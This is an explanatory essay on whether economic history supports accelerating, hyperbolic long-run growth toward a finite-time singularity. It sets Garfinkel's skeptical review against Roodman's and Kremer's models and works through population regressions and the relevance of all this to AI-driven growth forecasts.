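# Does economic history point toward a singularity? The evidence for and against accelerating long-run growth

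## The claim, the objection and the mathematics of accelerating growth

The world economy grows by roughly 3% a year. Over the coming centuries that rate could hold, fall back toward zero or rise to levels nobody has seen, and researchers disagree about how much the distant past can help in judging which. Hardly anyone disputes that output grows far faster now than it did one thousand or ten thousand years ago. Some researchers read the whole record as a single accelerating process that, if it continued, would reach infinite output at a finite date, perhaps within a few decades. Ben Garfinkel (2020) reviewed the evidence for that reading in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and found very little of it before the Industrial Revolution.

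### What has grown, and how fast

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises each year, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double at that rate. The doubling time in years is about 69 divided by the percentage, so GWP doubles in 23 years at 3% growth. Current growth is close to 3%. The Korea Times (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reports that the International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, and 3.4% in 2027.

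In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman puts world output in 2019 at about $74 trillion in 1990 dollars, twice its level in 2000. His series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a conventional figure for bare subsistence. Output therefore doubled fifteen or sixteen times in 12,000 years. At a constant growth rate, each doubling would have taken nearly 800 years, but the last one took 19. The early figure is partly guesswork, but even an error of a factor of ten in either direction would not make these figures consistent with a constant growth rate. Such errors can easily change the shape of the path between the two dates, though, and most of the dispute is about that shape.

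Two upheavals stand out in the history of economic growth. In the Neolithic Revolution, which began around 10,000 BCE, people in several regions moved from foraging to farming. In the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the 18th century, production moved to machines and eventually to fossil fuels.

The claim about acceleration concerns total output, not output per person. Total output grows at roughly the rate of population growth plus the rate of growth in output per person, and until about 1800 nearly all of the growth came from population. The economist Brad DeLong, in a chapter on the history of growth, estimates that the average person in 1800 lived at best twice as well as the average person in the year 1, which implies growth of less than 0.04% a year. Economists call such an economy Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus: extra output feeds extra people, and income per person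 stays near subsistence. So any premodern acceleration has to show up mainly in population figures.

### The growth equation

One short equation covers both steady and accelerating growth:

g = a × Y^B

Here Y is output, g is its growth rate, a is a constant and B is the growth exponent, which measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues first applied the equation to human population in 1960, as Roodman (2020) recounts in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his essay.

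If B = 0, the growth rate is a whatever the economy's size, so growth is exponential and the doubling time is fixed. Any B above 0 gives superexponential growth, in which the percentage rate itself rises as output grows. B = 1 gives strict hyperbolic growth, in which an economy twice the size grows twice as fast. With B = 0.5, the economy has to become four times as large before its growth rate doubles.

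To solve the equation, note that the growth rate is the change in output divided by output, so that

dY/dt = a × Y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by Y^(1+B) and integrating from today, when output is Y₀, gives for any B above 0

Y(t) = (Y₀^(−B) − aBt)^(−1/B)

The quantity in brackets shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero. Because the power outside is negative, output at that moment is infinite. The date is t = Y₀^(−B)/(aB), and since a × Y₀^B is just today's growth rate, it simplifies to

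years until infinity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

The formula contains neither the size of the economy nor the constant a. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. The table shows the results for an economy now growing at 3%, including when growth passes 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive growth" in this debate.

| Growth exponent B | First doubling | Second doubling | Growth passes 30% a year | Output becomes infinite |
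|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 years | 23 years | never | never |
| 0.55 | 19 years | 13 years | after 55 years | after 61 years |
| 1 | 17 years | 8 years | after 30 years | after 33 years |

The middle row uses Roodman's own estimate of B for world output since 10,000 BCE, which has a standard error of 0.05. His fitted model gives an earlier median date, 2047. Starting from 2019, the simple formula would give that date only if growth that year had been about 6.5%, roughly twice what it was. With B = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 33 years. The first doubling takes a similar time in all three cases, but by the end of it they are growing at 3%, 4.4% and 6%.

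The value of B caused some confusion in the debate. Garfinkel defined the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis as the claim that, from at least the start of the Neolithic Revolution until the 20th century, the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy. Taken literally, this means B = 1. Roodman objected in a reply to Garfinkel's post that a singularity requires only B above 0, so evidence against strict proportionality might not refute the broader claim. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. He had tested the weaker claim on population estimates and the stricter one on archaeological data, which could reveal only large differences in B, and he agreed that mixing the two tests could mislead.

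The distinction matters because population and output can have different exponents. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that a simple hyperbola (B = 1) fits estimated world population from the year 1 to 1973 better than it fits world output. Output over the same period closely follows a quadratic hyperbola, which corresponds to B = 0.5 in the notation above, not far from Roodman's figure.

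### What the infinity means

No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so if a growth equation reaches infinity at some date, one of its assumptions must fail before then. One that may fail is the assumption that growth feeds back on itself instantly. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) makes the point, for a family of such models, that the infinity comes from the continuous approximation and that the same model never diverges when run in discrete time steps.

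Modeling growth in discrete steps removes the infinity, but output still explodes. If the B = 1 economy from the table grows once a year instead of continuously, its output is about 12 times its starting level after 33 years and more than a million times after 40. So if B really is above 0, scarce resources, physical limits, or a weakening of the feedback from output to growth would have to stop the explosion.

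The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, therefore treat the singular date as marking a change of regime. They place it at 2052, give or take ten years, and suggest that friction and the finite size of the system smooth the approach to it. World population growth peaked around 1970, some eighty years before their date, which they take as a sign that the transition has already begun. Roodman interprets the extrapolation more loosely, suggesting that it may be "directional": output will not become infinite, but it could rise enormously, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on.

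The title of Garfinkel's post plays on a second meaning of "singularity". Vernor Vinge popularised the word in a 1993 essay on the coming "technological singularity", and *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes that later authors have built models on several definitions of it. The mathematical sense does not involve machines, so even a growth equation fitted to medieval population estimates can have a singularity.

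### Three readings of the past

The broadest interpretation is that a single process, with B above 0, has continuously accelerated growth since the Neolithic, and that the Industrial Revolution was a fast stretch of it. Garfinkel calls this the "stable dynamics" view. Its best-known theoretical support comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who argued in 1993 that more people produce more ideas. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, interprets the record this way in *Historical economic growth trends*. It finds that growth rates in its data span five orders of magnitude and rise roughly in line with the size of the economy.

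A rival account divides economic history into growth modes, which are long periods of roughly constant exponential growth, each overtaken by a faster one. Growth accelerates only in the transitions between modes. The economist Robin Hanson built the standard model of this kind in 2000.

The phase transition view is the most modest. It holds that a slow-growing economy became a fast-growing one around the Industrial Revolution, when some barrier fell, a tipping point was reached or a new feedback loop began. It doesn't require earlier growth to have followed a simple curve. Garfinkel leans toward this view. If premodern growth was not hyperbolic, he thinks it was most likely messy and hard to describe, with a rough ceiling on how fast any economy could grow.

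All three views allow for slow growth in 5000 BCE and fast growth in 1950, so a good fit to the full record does little to distinguish them. In Garfinkel's illustration, the world does not grow at all before 1700 and then grows at a steady 2%. A regression of growth on size over the whole period would still return a B significantly above 0, even though growth accelerates only once. The views differ on the centuries before the Industrial Revolution. Only continuous acceleration requires the growth rate to have been rising already, at least on average, between the spread of farming and about 1500 or 1700.

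### Garfinkel's objection

Garfinkel posted his findings on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, in September 2020, as the summary of a long and informal document. His main claims are these:

- The evidence gives very little support to the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, and a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits it at least as well.
- Most premodern growth data is extremely unreliable; as far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book.
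- The datasets with the firmest empirical basis are at least weakly in tension with the hypothesis.
- Kremer's theory is sensitive to one key parameter, and may no longer yield hyperbolic growth if more recent data supplies the estimate.
- The theory probably overstates how much innovation drove premodern growth, a point he rests on what he calls "shallow reading" in the history of agriculture.

Garfinkel also concludes more generally that "we are in a state of significant ignorance about pre-modern growth rates." This limits his own case as well as Kremer's. If the early numbers are close to guesses, they can neither establish nor refute a long acceleration, and in the discussion under the post he says only that the two stories are "at least comparably plausible". His argument removes a source of support that many readers thought the hypothesis had. About the future, he concludes only that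 there is less reason to expect an explosion in growth than one might otherwise suppose.

Garfinkel's conflict with Roodman, whose report came out three months earlier, is easy to overstate because they make different comparisons. Roodman mostly asks whether accelerating growth describes the record better than a constant rate does, and the long series leaves little doubt that it does. Garfinkel compares acceleration with a step change, which is much harder to rule out. A reader can accept that growth has not been constant since the Neolithic and still doubt that it was accelerating in the year 1000.

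The answer matters to AI forecasters because if the growth rate has risen with the size of the economy for ten thousand years, a further acceleration would be unsurprising. Roodman names AI as its most plausible cause. Tom Davidson notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043. If the Industrial Revolution was instead a single event, the case for an AI-driven explosion has to rest much more on what AI itself can do.

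## Growth theory: when more people make growth accelerate

The usual explanation for accelerating growth is a feedback loop. People have ideas, ideas raise output, extra output feeds extra people, and the larger population has more ideas. Growth can accelerate, hold steady or fade, depending on how strongly each step affects the next. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, expressed this relationship as a short formula for the growth exponent B, and the theoretical dispute is largely about one number in that formula.

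### Why more people could mean more ideas

Any number of people can use an idea without leaving less of it for others, which isn't true of a plough or a sack of grain. Economists call this property nonrivalry. Working out a new crop rotation, for example, takes the same effort whether ten farmers adopt it or ten million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and everyone in it can use all of them.

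More people make growth accelerate only where ideas can spread. Roodman notes that a virus particle can pass a useful mutation only to its own descendants, while people can pass a discovery to strangers through language. He therefore thinks it problematic to start a growth model before language evolved, some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Kremer starts his main series a million years ago, arguing that *Homo erectus* already invented tools.

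The argument is older than Kremer's paper. The economist Simon Kuznets wrote in 1960 that a larger population contains more potential inventors, and that crowding them into cities makes each of them more productive. Julian Simon built on this in books of the 1970s and 1980s. In 1988 the demographer Ronald Lee derived accelerating population growth from a different mechanism, Ester Boserup's idea that crowding forces people to adopt new techniques because the old ones can no longer feed them. Kremer objects that if hardship drives invention, rising incomes should have slowed it, whereas over most of history incomes and the pace of invention rose together. He took his own technology equation from Paul Romer's 1990 theory of modern growth, in which technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers, and his contribution was to put it into a Malthusian model.

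### Kremer's model step by step

Output depends on technology A, population P and land, and the amount of land does not change. Counting the available land as 1 gives

Y = A × P^(1−s)

where s is the land share, the fraction of output that would go to landowners if every input earned what it adds at the margin. Dividing by P gives income per person:

y = A × P^(−s)

With s = 1/3, doubling the population without new technology lowers income per person by about a fifth, because twice as many people work the same land.

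The Malthusian assumption is that population responds quickly to any rise or fall in income, which keeps income per person at a constant subsistence level m. This means that A = m × P^s, so technology grows at s times the rate of population. When s is one-third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

The remaining piece is an equation for new ideas:

dA/dt = a × P^b × A^c

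The exponent b measures how inventions scale with the number of people. It is above 1 if people stimulate each other's thinking, as Kuznets believed, and below 1 if many of them waste effort inventing the same thing. The exponent c measures how existing technology affects the next invention. Dividing by A gives technology's growth rate, a × P^b × A^(c−1). Replacing A with m × P^s, and dividing by s to get from technology growth to population growth, gives

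population growth rate = constant × P^(b + s(c−1))

so that

B = b + s(c − 1)

Kremer's simplest version sets b = 1 and c = 1, which makes B = 1 and growth strictly hyperbolic. If c = 0 instead, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage, but with a land share of s = 1/3, B falls only to 2/3. The drop is small because technology grows much more slowly than population. At that land share, population has to grow eightfold for technology to double.

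In this model, P is the number of people who can learn from one another, however slowly, so a country's own size may not matter. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire but is rich because it can use technology from everywhere. He also offers an explanation for why populous countries such as India and China have done poorly in modern research. If poverty makes people less inventive, population growth unrelated to technology could reduce a country's inventions by making people poorer. With a land share of one-third, this would require each person's chance of inventing something to rise faster than the cube of income. The problem disappears over the long run in a Malthusian world, because income per person stays constant while population rises.

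The model cannot be exactly right about subsistence, since population takes time to respond. Kremer shows that with a realistic lag, income rises slowly, and technology eventually improves faster than any population can multiply. Income per person then rises rapidly, and birth rates fall. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) presents a later growth model in which living standards also nearly stagnate for thousands of years and then rise suddenly. This family of theories therefore predicts long stagnation in living standards, so such stagnation is not evidence against it.

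A more serious difficulty is that population history alone cannot determine b and c, because many pairs of values give the same B. At the extreme, b = 0 and c = 4 also yield B = 1 when s is one-third, which would mean that technological growth depended on existing technology and not at all on population. Kremer rules this out because technology roughly doubled in the postwar decades, which with c = 4 would have raised its growth rate eightfold, and no such rise occurred. To estimate the two exponents, he assumed that B had historically been 1 and combined this with the modern growth rates of technology (2% a year) and population (1%). That gave b = 6/5 and c = 2/5. These values can't support the claim that B was 1, because he assumed it to derive them.

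### The evidence that technology produced people

In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) point out that Kremer assumed the Malthusian step, in which better technology enlarges the population but leaves income per person unchanged. They test this assumption by comparing countries over the years 1 to 1500.

Dense populations might have caused good technology rather than resulted from it, so Ashraf and Galor needed differences in technology that population had not caused. They used the date when each region began farming, because an early start gave societies a technological lead that lasted into the Middle Ages. Some hidden factor could still have produced both early farming and later density, so they went further back, to the number of domesticable wild plant and animal species each region had in prehistory. Those species affected when farming began but,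 the argument goes, had little to do with the land's fertility thousands of years later, once crops and livestock had spread.

Regions with better technology or more productive land had significantly denser populations in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Neither technology nor land productivity had a significant effect on income per person, and the estimated effects on income were about a tenth the size of those on density. Ashraf and Galor got similar results with a direct index of technological sophistication. They also looked at changes over time, which removes the influence of permanent differences between countries. Where technology had advanced more between 1000 BCE and the year 1, population density rose more over the next thousand years, but income per person did not.

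The finding about population density is stronger than the finding that incomes stayed flat. Early population estimates have problems too, but early incomes are much harder to estimate, and some of the standard figures, such as Roodman's $400 per person, are conventions. If scholars partly assumed that early incomes were flat, finding that they were flat is weaker evidence.

Even if both halves are right, they support only one link in the loop. Ashraf and Galor note that a Malthusian economy behaves this way whenever income raises population growth and land is scarce, wherever the technology comes from. Their result fits technology improving at a steady rate for outside reasons as well as it fits Kremer's model. Acceleration depends on a different link, the one from people to ideas.

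### If ideas get harder to find

In the summary of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel doesn't name the parameter whose newer estimates might undo Kremer's prediction. It is probably c, and the estimates probably come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). Charles Jones, who co-wrote that paper, also did the earlier work that persuaded Kremer to include c.

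Romer's equation has c = 1, so a constant number of researchers should keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. Bloom and colleagues tested this by measuring research productivity, which they define as growth divided by research effort. For the United States as a whole, they measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that capital and labour do not account for. They measured research effort as spending on research, software and other creative work, divided by the wages of highly educated workers. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold while total factor productivity growth has roughly halved, so each unit of effort yields about one forty-first of the growth it did then.

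That decline is partly due to technology being far more advanced than it was, which makes it harder to improve. Bloom and colleagues measure this effect with an exponent β, the percentage by which research productivity falls when technology improves by 1%. In Kremer's notation, β is 1 − c. They estimate β at 3.4 for the US economy, so doubling the level of technology makes further percentage gains more than ten times as hard to achieve.

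Putting that figure into Kremer's formula, with b = 1 and s = 1/3, gives B = 1 − 3.4/3, or about −0.13. An exponent of exactly 3 would give zero. Population would grow roughly exponentially, perhaps slowing a little as it got larger, without a singularity. This calculation is a reconstruction, not a published result, and Garfinkel's may differ, but it supports his claim that the prediction is fragile.

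The land share matters nearly as much as c. Kremer describes one-third as a generous estimate, based on sharecropping contracts in which landlords usually took less than half of the crop. When he adds capital to the model, he also tries a land share of 0.1. The same formula applies there, and the table shows B for different combinations, all with b = 1.

| Land share s | c = 1: ideas get no harder | c = 0: each idea adds a fixed amount | c = −2.4: the US estimate |
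|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

Acceleration disappears only in the top right corner. With the US estimate, growth accelerates at any land share below about 0.29, so the calculation shows only that B could have been near zero.

Kremer's value differs so much from that of Bloom and colleagues mostly because they count different things as the input to research. When c is below 1, B is positive if b/(1 − c) is larger than the land share. In an economy growing steadily, that ratio is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of the research input. Kremer used population, which gives 2% divided by 1%, or 2. Bloom and colleagues used research effort, which grew by 4.3% a year, and their β implies a ratio of about 0.3. Research effort seems the better choice for a modern economy, because population doesn't capture the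 rising share of people doing research. But part of the growth in recorded research probably replaced unrecorded tinkering, in which case the true ratio is somewhat higher.

Whether ideas are getting harder to find also depends on how one measures technology. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a percentage improvement, and admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper. An essay published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, illustrates the difference with corn yields. Between 1980 and 2008 American agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields grew, that same annual gain fell from 1.5% to 1%. Ideas therefore got harder to find if measured by percentage gains, but not if measured in bushels. The choice of definition makes no difference to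 Kremer's formula, though. A constant gain from constant research means c = 0, which leaves B at 2/3. Growth can still accelerate when ideas get harder to find in percentage terms; with a land share of one-third, c has to fall below −2 before acceleration stops.

The exponent also varies widely between fields. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues find a β of only 0.2, even though doubling the density of transistors now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s (a figure repeated in the journal version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues 2020). β is low because density grew so fast, at about 35% a year, that research productivity fell only slightly with each doubling. Most of their estimates for crops lie between 2.5 and 7.2, though one for cotton is below zero. The two for corn, 4.5 and 7.2, are far above the value of 1 that the OECD example implies, which makes sense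 only if research specific to corn was rising steeply while agricultural research as a whole was not. None of these figures can be used directly in Kremer's formula, because neither transistor density nor yield per acre is equivalent to his A. The figure for the whole economy is the closest match.

### Does a modern estimate apply to ancient farming?

However, American laboratories since 1930 may have little in common with Bronze Age farmers. In 2000 BCE nobody was paid to do research, and improvements came from practice, accident and imitation. Ideas also don't necessarily get steadily harder to find. In two areas of cancer research, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it declined, and they suggest that ideas in some fields get easier to find before they get harder.

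Kremer's population table gives this reply some support. Between 10,000 BCE and 1800 the estimated population rose from 4 million to 900 million, a factor of 225. With B = −0.13, the growth rate should have halved. In the table it rises about 130-fold, from 0.0045% to 0.58% a year. The early numbers are poor, but no plausible error could make a halving look like a 130-fold rise. So either c was higher in the past, land's weight in production was less than one-third, or something outside the model raised growth.

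However, that does little to help the case for continuous acceleration. The theory is appealing because a single equation with stable exponents covers twelve thousand years. If c was around 1 for ancient farmers and is −2.4 for modern laboratories, the growth process itself has changed, which is close to the phase transition view. Letting c differ between eras also allows the model to fit almost any history.

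Garfinkel also makes an argument against the model that he concedes is a little unfair. Suppose ideas get even slightly harder to find as technology advances. The model then implies that if as many people had lived in 10,000 BCE as in 2020, those hunter-gatherers would soon have had faster growth than anyone has today, because they would have had as many inventors as we do and all the easy discoveries still to make. He finds this hard to believe, and thinks the model's explanation leaves out institutions, culture and sources of energy.

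Roodman answered, in the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that economists' "technology" already includes institutions, culture and anything else that affects how much a society gets out of its inputs. A larger population may also contain more societies, which happen on different arrangements and copy the ones that work. Garfinkel doubts that institutions develop by accumulating ideas in this way, and suspects that deeper structural forces shape them. His doubt seems reasonable, because although putting everything that raises output into A keeps the accounting consistent, the equation for new ideas then has to describe the spread of property law as well as the plough, and Kremer gives no separate reason why it should.

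### Why some models cannot explode

Most growth models never produce infinite output in finite time, because they leave out part of the feedback loop between output and the inputs that produce it. In the model that Robert Solow published in the 1950s, part of each year's output goes into new capital, but labour and technology grow at rates set outside the model. Capital alone runs into diminishing returns. If it accounts for 30% of output, doubling capital while holding everything else fixed raises output by only 23%. Investment therefore can't sustain growth by itself, and in the long run income per person rises only as fast as the assumed improvement in technology allows.

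*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) reviews a number of papers that project world output to 2100. In most of their models, the path of technology is an input, typically growth at a constant rate, and in all of them the path of labour is also an input. Their forecasts of steady growth are therefore weak evidence against acceleration, because these models cannot produce it.

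Growth can accelerate when output is reinvested in every input, including technology. In standard models, doubling both capital and labour doubles output, so if technology improves as well, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns. Roodman found that his accelerating equation for world output is a special case of Solow's framework in which output is reinvested in the inputs at fixed rates.

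Under those conditions acceleration survives even when ideas get much harder to find. Suppose that output is A × X, where X stands for all the inputs other than technology, and that people reinvest a fixed share of output in X. Each unit of X then produces A units of output, so X grows at a rate proportional to A. Any improvement in technology permanently raises the growth rate of X. As X grows faster and faster, the number of inventors eventually outruns the rising difficulty of invention, however steep it is. Working through the algebra with the same equation for new ideas, the growth exponent for output settles at

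B = b / (b + 2 − c)

With b = 1 and c = 1 this is 0.5, close to Roodman's estimate for world output. With the US value of c it is about 0.19. Growth still accelerates without limit, but slowly. An economy already on that path and growing at 3% would be about 180 years from its singularity, compared with 33 years when B = 1.

Davidson applies the increasing-returns argument to AI that can replace human labour, which would allow output to be used to obtain more labour. The argument gives less support to a premodern acceleration, because farmers could not produce land the way later firms produced machines. Once the calculation includes a fixed amount of land, b must again be larger than s(1 − c), and the worry that B was near zero returns.

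But land was not completely fixed, since farmers drained marshes and terraced hillsides. If farmland grew by half a percent for every one percent increase in population, the land share in Kremer's formula would in effect fall from one-third to one-sixth. B would then be 0.43, even with the discouraging American estimate of c.

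## Curves fitted to world population

Theory allows the growth exponent B to be anywhere from slightly below zero to 1, so several researchers have tried to estimate it from historical data. They mostly use population, because population estimates go back much further than income estimates.

### The doomsday equation

Biologists often assume that animal populations grow more slowly as they become crowded, because individuals compete for the same food. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, suggested that humans might differ because they can communicate. If people form coalitions, a larger population may cope better with nature, and its growth rate may rise with its size.

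To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that seemed to copy another. The best-fitting curve was

population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

where the years left run until 2026.87. In terms of the growth equation, B is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so growth was almost exactly proportional to population. The population doubles whenever about half of the remaining time has passed. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was 7%.

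The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, which is a Friday in 2026. The standard error on the date was 5.5 years, and Kremer presumes the forecast was a joke. But von Foerster and colleagues also made the more serious claim that the trend was old enough for earlier rulers to have found it. They calculated that with the equation and the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

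For three decades, world population exceeded the formula's predictions. It grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, when the formula implied about 1.6%, and it reached 5.3 billion in 1990, compared with a predicted 5.0 billion. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994. But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s. By the 1980s it was 1.8% a year, while the formula implied 2.4%, so the lead could not last. In early October 2026, five weeks before the predicted date, the world has about 8.3 billion people, compared with the 1.7 trillion given by the formula.

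This failure is weak evidence about growth before 1960. Kremer's model also predicts that population growth eventually falls, because richer people have fewer children. The curve's fit to the distant past matters more here, and it depends on which population estimates one uses. For the year 1, the formula gives 95 million people, while Kremer used an estimate of 170 million three decades later.

Graphs can also make the fit look better than it is. *1960*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, plots the time the world economy took to double against the date, and describes a near-perfect straight line pointing to the early 21st century. Its horizontal axis shows years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale. The two centuries from 1800 to 2000 therefore take up as much room as the 2,200 years before them, and modern growth fills much of the graph.

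### Kremer's regressions

Kremer tested the relationship more directly by comparing each period's growth rate with the population at its start. His data cover 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990, and his basic equation is a straight line:

growth rate (% a year) = constant + c × population (billions)

Strictly hyperbolic growth would make c positive and the constant zero, while growth at the same average rate throughout history would do the reverse. Kremer estimated c at 0.524, with a standard error of 0.026, and found a constant very close to zero. Each additional billion people was therefore associated with growth about half a percentage point faster. Population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

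The result holds up in several variations. Using only the periods after 200 BCE gives a c of 0.537. Two other scholars' population series give about 0.5, and a third gives 0.82, though from only five observations. Population also predicts growth when Europe, China and India are each taken separately. With c at 0.524, the 3.02 billion people alive in 1960 imply growth of 1.6% a year and a singularity in 2023, close to the date in *Doomsday*.

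Fitting a straight line through zero means assuming that the exponent B is 1, so Kremer also estimated B. He got values from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he included the years after 1960. He advises treating these estimates with caution, because quite different exponents fit the data almost equally well.

His population figures also show how steady the relationship was. The last column of the table below gives the value of a in the equation "growth rate = a × population" that would take population from its level at the start of each period to its level at the end. Under strict hyperbolic growth, a would be the same in every row.

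| Period | Population (millions) | Average growth per year | Growth per year for each billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 0.004% | 1.0% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 to 50 | 0.06% | 4.5% |
| 1000 BCE–year 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 1.4% |
| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| 1000–1700 | 265 to 610 | 0.12% | 0.3% |
| 1700–1900 | 610 to 1,625 | 0.49% | 0.5% |
| 1900–1970 | 1,625 to 3,693 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
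| 1970–1990 | 3,693 to 5,333 | 1.8% | 0.4% |

The last column hardly changes from 1700 to 1970, and its value in that period matches Kremer's coefficient. Before 1700 it varies by a factor of more than twenty. That variation barely affects his regression. Every growth rate before 1700 is tiny compared with the 2% of the 1960s, so a line that fits the last three centuries will pass close to all the earlier points, whatever pattern they follow.

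Population growth rose after the first few thousand years of farming, then showed no clear trend for a long time. Population grew by about 0.12% a year in the last millennium BCE and at the same rate between 1000 and 1700 CE, when there were several times as many people.

In the self-published paper *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research*, Nielsen (2017) argues instead that a single hyperbola describes growth across the last two millennia and that the supposed take-off around the Industrial Revolution is an illusion. He plots 1 divided by population. If B is 1, this number falls by the same amount every year, so the hyperbola becomes a straight line, which has no take-off point.

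The method is good, and the last column of the table measures the steepness of that line. Nielsen, using different population estimates, finds a single slope of 0.43 in the table's units, but he draws this line only from the year 1000 onward. He says there was a "massive transition" from a faster hyperbola to a slower one between about 500 BCE and 500 CE, so even on his account no single curve fits the whole period from the Neolithic to the present. Kremer's figures also produce a line that gets noticeably steeper around 1700.

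### The record before industry

Kremer anticipated the objection that the relationship he found might hold only after the Industrial Revolution. He pointed out that population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. The growth rate therefore roughly doubled before industry could have affected it.

That is a slow acceleration. A single equation reproduces both averages only if B is about 0.26. If B had been 1, population would have grown from 170 million to 545 million in about 170 years, instead of the 1,600 years it took in Kremer's table.

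Even this much depends on the estimate for the year 1. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied at length to Garfinkel's post, noted that an error of a factor of 1.5 in that figure would matter a great deal. If the true population was 255 million, growth was 0.042% a year before the year 1 and 0.047% after it, and the acceleration almost disappears. (Errors of that size are plausible for estimates this old.)

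In *Population and Technology*, a preliminary draft, Birchenall (2007) ran a more formal test by estimating the exponent, B, on samples ending at different dates. Like von Foerster, he fitted the curve to population levels over time, using Kremer's data with some additions. On the full series, B was 0.92, with infinite population in 2040. On data up to 200 BCE, it was 0.43, which would have put the singularity in 1303. On data up to 1500, it was −0.03, with a standard error of 0.03, so growth was indistinguishable from exponential.

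A statistician in 1500 with these figures would therefore have found no singularity and expected fewer than a billion people in the year 2000. This is hard to reconcile with the claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I. The 1500 estimate has a technical weakness, because the fitting procedure failed to converge when Birchenall started it from values of B above zero. But his graph of growth rates against population before 1400 also shows no strong relationship.

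The positive result for the sample ending in 200 BCE is weaker evidence for the hyperbolic view than it looks. That sample starts a million years ago, so it includes both the very slow growth of foragers and the much faster growth that followed the spread of farming. A single jump in the growth rate at the start of farming would also produce a positive B.

Garfinkel's own regressions, which he describes in the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, avoid most of this problem by starting in 10,000 BCE. He estimated B by fitting "growth rate = a × P^B" to the earliest growth rates, then refitting it as he added each later observation. B does not become significantly greater than zero until about 1750, and before then it is significantly less than 1. On data up to 1700, the confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

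If the data are reliable, this interval rules out strict hyperbolic growth. It does not show that growth was exponential, because it includes both zero and the 0.26 implied by Kremer's long averages. His table has only 21 growth rates between 10,000 BCE and 1700, and several reflect plagues or invasions, so a weak acceleration would be hard to detect.

Errors in the data may also lower the estimate. As Kremer explains, if historians underestimate the population at some date, the growth that follows looks faster than it was. Low population then appears to go with high growth, the reverse of what the theory predicts. This could explain some of the gap between Garfinkel's estimate and 1.

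The result also depends on how the observations are weighted. Giving long periods more weight is reasonable, because a single war or epidemic has less effect on growth averaged over a long period. When Garfinkel weighted each growth rate by the length of its period, B was significantly above zero for most of the series, though still below 1. That result came mostly from one observation, the slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, which gets 43% of the total weight because it covers 5,000 of the 11,700 years up to 1700. Without it, B is again not significantly above zero until around the Industrial Revolution.

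Whether to leave out the first observation is a matter of judgement. The Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis is supposed to hold from the beginning of the Neolithic, so the observation seems to belong in the test. But nearly everyone in this debate accepts that growth rose when people took up farming. They disagree about whether it kept rising afterwards, and one slow period at the very beginning is little evidence either way.

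The same choice explains much of the apparent conflict with Kremer. When he weights long periods more heavily, he reports that population is a significant predictor at all times after 4000 BCE. His series starts a million years ago, with periods that last hundreds of thousands of years and have almost no growth. When he weights all periods equally, the relationship is significant from 4000 BCE until the second century, as the Roman Empire begins to decline. It is significant again in 1000 and 1100, loses significance with the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and regains it after 1500. He argues that the theoretically correct critical values for this test are lower than the standard ones, and that by this more lenient threshold the relationship stays significant through all these setbacks.

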